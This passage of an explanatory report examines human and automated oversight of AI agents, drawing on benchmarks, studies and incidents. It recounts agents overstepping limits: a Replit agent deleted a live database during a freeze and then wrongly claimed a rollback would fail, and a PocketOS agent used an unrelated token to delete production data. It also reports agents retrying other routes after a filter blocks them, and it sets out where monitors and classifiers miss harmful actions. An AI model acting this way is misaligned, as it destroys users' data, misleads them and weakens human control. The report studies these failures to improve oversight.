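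Mitchell and colleagues dispute that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that better reasoning can make some failures more common, such as the tool hallucinations described earlier. That last point is weaker, because a newer agent may still make fewer errors overall.

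Participants in Dissanayake's experiment repaired a share of silent defects nearly twice as large in the second round than in the first, which gives the objection some support. But they had just seen the results of their earlier work, including failures they had not suspected. A person who clicks on a bad search result usually finds out at once, whereas a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, if anyone ever notices it. People can probably adapt to agents, but only if someone tells them what they missed.

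### Planted errors, rotation and practice without AI

Planted errors can provide this feedback. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations insert known errors into an agent's output and check whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The retailer could add invented refund records to those awaiting review, each with an account number that does not match the customer's file, and make sure that none of these refunds is paid.

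Small batches of planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If an employee finds 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The retailer would need to pool results over months, or across the whole team, before drawing firm conclusions. The rate also applies only to the kinds of error the retailer planted. In Dissanayake's experiment, reviewers would have looked excellent on a test with only billing defects and very poor on one with only timetable defects.

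To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. An employee at the refund desk might spend one day in ten handling claims from start to finish, finding the courier's record, reading the policy and entering the payment. On those days, the retailer would lose the time the agent normally saves, but experienced staff would stay familiar with the work and new employees would have a chance to learn it.

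Employers can rotate people for a similar purpose, either between different tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Switching tasks gives reviewers a rest from monitoring but may leave them less familiar with each task. Alternating between working with and without AI on the same task seems better for preventing skill loss, because reviewers get the same rest and also practice the task.

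An employer could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. The coding experiment gives this idea some support, since people who repaired silent defects took longer and spent a greater share of their time not typing. Heart rate and eye movements were not reliable signs of success. But employees who know their employer is timing them can leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn that employers could use the data for workplace surveillance.

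These proposals come from research on automation, human-computer interaction and related fields. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who review agents. The retailer could run such a test by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to practice regularly without AI and comparing how many planted errors each half finds over the following year.

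## How can a reviewer judge side effects and irreversible actions?

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that was not part of its task. Suppose the refund agent pays the right customer $180 for the missing coat, but also cancels her order for a pair of boots going to the same address. The employee who requested the refund checks only the payment, which doesn't show the cancellation, so the job looks finished.

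*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent completes a harmless task but also causes damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Because the task succeeded, the user may assume that nothing went wrong and skip the investigation that a failure would probably have prompted.

### Penalties for change

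The problem came up earlier in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because a room or an office may already be arranged the way people want it.

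They suggested an "impact regularizer", which subtracts a penalty for changing the environment from the reward:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × *D*

*D* measures how much has changed, and λ sets how heavily the change counts. *D* should compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, rather than with the starting state. An agent penalized for distance from the starting state would also resist changes that other people make. "Doing nothing" is still hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

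Later proposals measure which options an action removes. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*), 0),

where the sum runs over *N* possible states. For each state *x*, *r*₀(*x*) is how easily the agent could have reached it after doing nothing, and *r*₁(*x*) is how easily the agent can reach it now, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are five possible states of a customer's file, and all five would have been fully reachable. If the agent merges two accounts and can no longer reach two of the five, *D* is 2/5, or 0.4. With a task reward of 1 and a λ of 0.5, merging the accounts earns 0.8. A slower method that keeps every state reachable and has a task reward of 0.9 is then the better choice.

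Attainable utility preservation, a proposal by Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states:

*D* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could pursue an additional goal *i* after action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(∅) is how well it could after doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent also loses reward for gaining abilities, such as access to accounts that the task does not require. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) develops a related idea, in which the agent considers tasks that someone might give it later.

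All of these formulas need a baseline of what would have happened without the agent. Researchers can get one in a simulation by running the same hour twice, once with the agent and once without it. The retailer's employee sees only what happened with the agent. If the stock of coats falls from 14 to 13, the agent may have reserved a replacement, or another customer may have bought a coat. The employee also has no list of possible states and no agreed value for λ.

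A baseline would still not show which changes the employee wanted. The $180 payment may be hard to reverse, but it is the purpose of the task. A λ low enough to allow the payment may also allow an unwanted change of the same size. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, and that the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests.

### Changes that nobody authorised

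A simpler method is the before-and-after comparison mentioned earlier, in which a reviewer asks whether the task authorised each difference. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark, SABENCH, that does this with the log of the agent's changes. It defines collateral damage as

*CD* = *W* \ (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂),

where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A*₁ the changes the user authorised and *A*₂ routine record-keeping. The backslash means "except those in". In the refund example, *W* contains the payment, the email, a note in the file and the cancellation of the boots. The employee authorised the payment and the email, and the note is record-keeping, so only the cancellation remains.

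The log solves part of the baseline problem. If it contains no reservation, the agent did not directly reduce the stock of coats. A log also includes changes that later cancel out, such as an email that the agent sends and then deletes from the outbox. But the employee may have to look beyond the log for indirect effects, such as an automatic message to the warehouse after the cancellation.

The researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They built one of four traps into each task.

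| Trap | Request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguity** | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
| **Wrong target** | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| **Knock-on effects** | Move a meeting to 11 a.m. | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |
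| **Overreach** | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |

Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs counted as successful. The second figure is too high as a measure of unauthorised changes in runs that really succeeded, because the ambiguous tasks had no goal to meet and every run on them counted as successful. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Based on the published rates, about a third of failed runs on those tasks did too, so a visible failure is a good reason to check for side effects.

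Models that complete about the same share of tasks can differ in how often they make unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common in tasks that involved linked records, such as a recurring meeting or a ticket connected to an email.

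The researchers designed the tasks to elicit violations, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary office work. The benchmark also counts unauthorized actions without weighing their harm, so a needless comment and a leaked document each count as one violation. It does not count reading, so an agent that opened a stranger's file without changing anything would pass.

The researchers had an advantage over most reviewers because they listed the authorised changes before each run. The retailer's employee could make a similar list for refunds, which are all much alike. For an unusual request, the employee would have to decide what it allowed while looking at what the agent had already done.

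### What makes an action reversible

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. An employee can reinstate the order for the boots with one click while they are in stock, but not after another customer buys the last pair. Deleting a file can be permanent unless there is a recent copy elsewhere.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) contains agent runs built so that the last action looks harmless by itself and is risky only because of the state of the surrounding system. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how common such risks are, but it does reproduce the problem a reviewer faces when an approval request names an action without describing the state of the system. A reviewer judging an irreversible action needs to know what it will affect, whether a usable copy exists and how long the chance to undo it will last.

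### The deletions at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that hosts apps and their databases. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without his approval. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work.

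The rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would also reverse database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

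PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, had its live database deleted on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

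Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. He also says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

Even if the agent had asked for approval, a reviewer would have learned little from the command. It contained the operation "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning with "3d2c42fb", but did not indicate that the volume held live data. The reviewer would also have needed to know that the command went through an older programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

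Accounts of what PocketOS lost conflict because they describe different days. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion and still had no answer from Railway about recovery. The newest backup he could use was three months old, because Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. PocketOS had restored that backup and was helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

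Railway then recovered the missing data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data" and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery, which it describes as "apparently in full". Reports that PocketOS permanently lost three months of bookings are therefore out of date, although the claim that everything came back comes mainly from Railway.

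Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes. They count from when they made contact with each other, and by then PocketOS had been without its recent data for more than a day.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user could have known beforehand** | The documentation described how to undo database changes | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
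| **What the user did not know** | That the freeze would not block the agent | That the token could delete live data |
| **Who reviewed the deletion beforehand** | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Available backups** | Saved states of the app, and Replit's backups | A three-month-old copy, and Railway's offsite backups |
| **What was recoverable** | The database | The database, according to Railway |

In both cases, the user at first wrongly believed that the data was gone. Lemkin relied on the agent's word, and Crane could not see Railway's offsite copies. Before relying on an agent's answer, a reviewer should therefore check the documentation or ask the hosting company whether the action can be reversed.

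The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, leaving the show unable to air.

### Deleted files, sent emails and payments

Restoring a deleted file from a good copy undoes the deletion. A sent email is harder to undo because the recipient has a copy that the sender doesn't control. If the retailer sends a customer another customer's address, it can send a correction, but it can't make her forget the address. About half of the SABENCH runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the workspace, where the user can do little to reverse them.

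A payment falls in between. If the refund agent pays a stranger, the retailer may be able to recover the $180 through the bank or persuade the stranger to return it, but the customer is still waiting for her money in the meantime. The recovery is a new transaction that compensates for the old one, and it may fail or cost more than $180 in staff time.

Some of the harm may also remain after the data is restored. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Railway could restore the database, but staff had already spent hours on emergency work.

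### Magentic-UI's action guard

Some agents stop for approval before actions that may be irreversible. The browser agent mentioned earlier does this with an "action guard" (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", clicking a button is "maybe irreversible" and scrolling is "never irreversible".
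2. The agent proposes an action, and the guard looks up its label before anything happens.
3. If the label is "never irreversible", the action goes ahead without review.
4. If the label is "always irreversible", the guard asks the user to approve or refuse the action.
5. If the label is "maybe irreversible", a language model examines the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

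The language model has to classify clicks as harmful or harmless because a button can open a menu or submit a payment. If the model wrongly treats a payment button as harmless, the user never gets the chance to refuse. For example, if the model refers 90% of harmful clicks to the user and the user refuses half of those, together they stop only 45%.

The labels also may not fit a particular action, because a developer assigns them to types of action without knowing the context. For example, the guard will request approval to upload a file to a private test folder, even though the upload may be easy to undo. Magentic-UI also limits damage without judging each action. It runs the agent's browser and code in isolated containers, and users can require approval before the agent visits a website that is not on their list.

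### When review beforehand pays

Review before an action is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *e* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody can recover afterwards, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is cheaper when

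*c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *e* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*e* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database. The chance of error is 0.002, the unrecoverable loss would be $50,000, the reviewer catches half of the errors and a review costs $2. The review prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 50,000 × 0.5 = $50, so it is well worth the $2. If the unrecoverable loss is only $20, the same review prevents an average loss of 2 cents and isn't worthwhile. The review breaks even when the unrecoverable loss is $2,000.

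These could be the same deletion with and without a backup. If the backup always works and restoring it costs $20 in labor, *L* is $20 even though the data is worth $50,000. But if a share *q* of restorations fail and each failure costs the full $50,000, the expected unrecoverable loss in dollars is 20 + 49,980 × *q*. This exceeds $2,000 when *q* is above about 4%, so a company that has never tested its backups may still want someone to review the deletion.

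Whether a refund is worth reviewing depends on how quickly the reviewer can check it. At $30 an hour, a four-minute review costs $2. If the agent has the same 0.002 chance of sending an unrecoverable $180 to the wrong person, a reviewer who catches half of these errors prevents an average loss of only 18 cents per refund, so the review is too expensive. But comparing two account numbers might take 20 seconds, which costs about 17 cents. If this catches 95% of wrong accounts, it prevents an average loss of 34 cents and is worth doing.

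A higher chance of error also makes review more valuable. At the 38.8% error rate on SABENCH's ambiguous tasks, a $2 review that catches half of the errors is worth its cost once the unrecoverable loss exceeds about $10. The retailer would do well to review ambiguous requests first, even if its true error rate were much lower than in a benchmark full of traps.

The rule leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of review. If the reviewer blocks 10% of correct actions and each one costs $5 in delay, the average cost rises by about 50 cents per action. The detection rate may also fall when people must answer many approval requests. The rule compares averages, so a small firm that could not survive a $50,000 loss may reasonably pay for more review than the rule implies. The loss should include harm to other people, such as the car rental companies that depended on PocketOS.

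### Snapshots, delays and staged changes

Organisations can also reduce *L* by making actions easier to undo, for example with snapshots, which save a system's state so that someone can restore it. A snapshot may cover less than users expect. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. A snapshot stored in the same place as the original may also be lost with it, as Crane feared had happened to his backups.

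Restoring a snapshot also removes the good changes people have made since it was taken. If the retailer restores yesterday's customer files to undo one mistake, it loses today's address changes and complaints. Neon, a database company, notes that there is no safe way to merge two copies of a database that have changed independently. PocketOS could have had this problem if its customers entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the newer data.

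A delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it takes effect. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. This would have been enough for Crane, who contacted the company within ten minutes. It would help less with an error that nobody notices right away. If an agent deletes a file on Friday afternoon and nobody looks for it until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have passed.

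The retailer could similarly hold emails for ten minutes and payments until the end of the day. A delay helps only if someone checks the held emails and payments before it ends, and it may do harm, for example when a customer urgently needs the money. It must also cover every way of sending an email or making a payment, since an agent may use one that employees rarely use.

In staged execution, the agent prepares its changes separately, and a person reviews them before they take effect. Railway's website can collect several changes and show how they would alter a project before the user applies them. For a refund, the agent could show the proposed payment, email and any changes to the customer's orders on one screen. The employee would then see that the boots were about to be cancelled while it was still easy to keep the order. The employee would still have to read carefully, because someone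 who looks only at the payment will miss the cancellation.

The agent must also be unable to change live data from the test environment. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but its token gave it access to live data. Replit now lets its agent edit only a development copy of a database. Even with this separation, a test can miss effects that depend on live conditions. An agent might delete an apparently unused customer record from the test copy without causing problems, even though a new order in the live system depends on that record.

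## Does approving actions one by one work?

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an agent's action before the agent executes it. This is an obvious safeguard for irreversible actions, but agents propose many actions, and people who answer many prompts pay less and less attention to them. This decline is called approval fatigue.

### What a prompt leaves out

For the missing coat, the employee might see "Pay $180 to account 30718842?" The employee can easily compare the amount with the order, but the prompt doesn't show whose account it is, where the agent found the account number or what the agent will do next. In software, a command can reveal even less. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives the example of "python script.py", which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the file contains. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was similarly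 uninformative.

A yes or no also leaves out the reason. An employee who refuses the payment may object to the account number or to paying at all, and the agent can't tell which. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach without rejecting the action.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer: about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

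About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible as long as dangerous requests look different from the rest, but a payment to a stranger's account looks like any other payment. Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they check.

### How often people approve and interrupt

The largest body of usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither post describes its sample or time period, so the increase may reflect different users or prompts rather than growing inattention.

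The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one just because they prefer another design.

Many users avoid some or all prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts users still see.

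Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits differ with experience, using data on people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

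Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but more than nine in ten turns still run uninterrupted. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by cause, and while 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came from the agent being slow or doing too much. The figures also don't show how any one person's habits change, because the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

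Anthropic analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, though that person may never have seen the call. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications one call at a time, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

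Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similarly low share in their coding sessions, where 0.3% of 355,942 actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletion. Searching for known patterns misses irreversible actions with ordinary names, but both figures suggest that most approval prompts concern actions a person could undo.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, and a reviewer refuses 80% of the harmful actions and 3% of the harmless ones. The reviewer refuses 4 harmful actions and about 30 of the 995 harmless ones, or 34 in all. Only about one refusal in eight is right. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are right is

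π*H* / [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*].

With π = 0.005, *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.03, this is 0.004 / 0.03385, or about 12%. A reviewer whose refusals usually turn out to be needless has reason to refuse less often, which will also lower the detection rate.

This fairly good reviewer approves 96.6% of the prompts. Someone who refuses 3% at random, without reading anything, approves 97% and will probably catch none of the five harmful actions. You therefore can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether people are inattentive or nearly all requests are harmless.

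Planting dangerous commands can show whether people catch them when approving actions one by one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

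Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in these data, but it compares different people, because each tester faced only one dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful on a real project. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote, and didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Even so, with a detection rate of 13.6%, moderate corrections for these limitations would still leave most dangerous commands undetected.

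### Rules that users write in advance

People could answer fewer prompts if they made some decisions beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Yan preregistered the experiment, publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data.

Participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails, meetings and an airport trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to allow each action, and another decided only on actions that a language model referred to them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private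 information.

| | Decided on every action | Decided on actions a model referred | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Time, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead under an "allow" rule.

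The reason this group approved so much is unclear. Some of the stricter participants had chosen "never" for private information, so the people who still received prompts about it were probably more permissive. That explains little about spending, because 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and still received those prompts. They approved unrequested travel insurance 61% of the time, compared with 35% in the group that decided on every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group only, which weakens the randomisation. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's result differed reliably only from that of the group that decided on every action.

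Some of the approved overreach was welcome. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged each action by whether they liked it, not whether they had requested it. An employee at the refund desk could similarly approve a generous voucher that the retailer never authorised.

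The middle group's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. The model was close to an ideal filter, referring all seven overreach actions to participants and only three of the 11 necessary ones, but participants still approved 46% of the overreach. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show how a good filter would affect someone who answers hundreds a day.

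Chen and colleagues (2026) compared oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, and their finding points the same way. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them.

### Automated review before the action

Software companies now use language models to screen actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which keeps those explanations from biasing its decision. A quick first pass is tuned to block too much rather than too little, and a slower second pass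 rechecks the actions it flagged.

The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Both passes together blocked 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. But they missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could range from under 10% to about 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "sort out the missing coat" authorises the agent to issue a refund but not to cancel the boots.

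Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August 2026, it still made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It continued to advise people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. At the severity level of damage to a live system, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

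The coding tool Cursor has a similar filter, which can open files before allowing or blocking an action. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Comparing the 4% with the 40% exaggerates the improvement, because the filter reviews only actions that allowlists and sandboxing have not already covered, while the 40% is a share of all actions in those organisations.

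Cursor tested the filter on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, and on invented dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak do not publish how many dangerous actions it missed. The filter saves users work because it rarely interrupts them, but that is not evidence that it makes them safer.

When either filter blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries another way. This spares the user a prompt but also gives the agent several chances to get around the filters. Claude Code therefore hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

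### An AI supervisor at the refund desk

A supervisor could also correct an action instead of blocking it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online retailer where small models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model received a record of the run so far and the proposed action, but no information about whether the run would fail. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

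To score a replacement, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action and let the worker model finish the job from there five times. They did the same with the original action and calculated

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

If the refund agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the correction and in one of five without it, causal repair is the difference, 60 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate removes the successes the agent would have had on a second try anyway.

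Five supervisors each watched 87 runs. Every supervisor intervened in almost all of the 62 runs heading for failure, but they raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. In the 25 runs heading for success, they intervened between one and eight times. They were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at choosing the right correction at the right time.

GPT-6.1 Sol raised the worker's success rate by 45 points when it saw the complete run and knew the run had failed, but by only 31 points when it supervised live. During live supervision, it often stepped in early and made the worker look something up, but the worker could still make the original mistake afterwards. A person who approves refunds one at a time has the same problem, because the decisive error may not have happened yet when they approve one.

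Canale and Soulis did not test people, and they chose runs that failed consistently. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, compared with 0.5% of the prompts in the base-rate example, so false alarms would matter far more in ordinary use.

### Fewer prompts, or none

The table below gives a rough comparison, using the 1,000 actions from the base-rate example. The alert reviewer refuses 80% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones. The tired reviewer catches only 5% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. In the third row, a filter refers 20 actions to the alert reviewer, including four of the five harmful ones. The last row uses the error rates Anthropic reports for its classifier.

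| | Prompts | Harmful actions stopped, of 5 | Harmless actions stopped, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every action, alert reviewer** | 1,000 | 4 | 30 |
| **Every action, tired reviewer** | 1,000 | 0.25 | 30 |
| **Referred actions, alert reviewer** | 20 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| **Filter alone** | 0 | 4.2 | 4 |

Asking the reviewer about all 1,000 actions gives a slightly better result than asking about 20, but only if the reviewer stays alert throughout. Asking only about consequential actions has the same weakness as Magentic-UI's action guard, because nobody sees a harmful action that the filter fails to flag.

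The filter alone looks best here, but its rates come from small or internal tests of one company's coding agent. The retailer would have to measure the rates for its own refund desk. It could also let the filter block actions and still require a person to approve large payments.

Batch review is another way to reduce interruptions. The agent could hold the day's 40 refunds until five o'clock and list each account number beside the one in the customer's file. The employee would make 40 comparisons in one sitting, and a mismatch would stand out. This works because none of the payments has gone out yet, but it would fail if the employee just clicked "approve all". People may also dislike leaving all the checking to the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points, though this preference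 doesn't show that they would find more errors that way.

Limits set in advance, such as a payment tool that accepts only the account linked to the order, need no attention from a reviewer while the agent runs. Broader limits are harder to enforce because software has to work out which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have left alone.

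### The case for anticipatory oversight

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that limits set in advance should be a central part of overseeing agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write the replies herself. If she only looks for patterns at the end of the month, the agent may already have revealed a student's unpublished results.

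One proposal is for the reviewer to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the reviewer reads the logs and revises the agenda. The agent still asks for approval, but the reviewer has decided in advance when it should.

The argument distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal reasons, which are broader and more lasting. The intention to send this draft is proximal, while a commitment to confidentiality is distal. A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behavior. An agent can track every proximal reason and still fail to track the distal ones, just as a self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly without tracking its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A reviewer who approves actions one by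 one mostly checks whether each makes sense by itself, and so can miss this failure.

Human employees learn distal reasons through training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that agents have no reliable equivalent, so someone has to write the reasons down. That person must answer for what the agent then does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

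Yan's participants mostly declined to decide in advance, and other people might do the same. But the participants were choosing among three options for very broad categories. A retailer can write narrower rules, such as paying refunds of up to $200 without asking unless the courier's record shows a delivery.

International guidance also combines oversight with limits of this kind. In May 2026, Singapore convened more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The tenth is human oversight. The others include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and interruptibility, which means that someone can stop it. The contributors also warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. That concern applies to automated filters, which need checking too.

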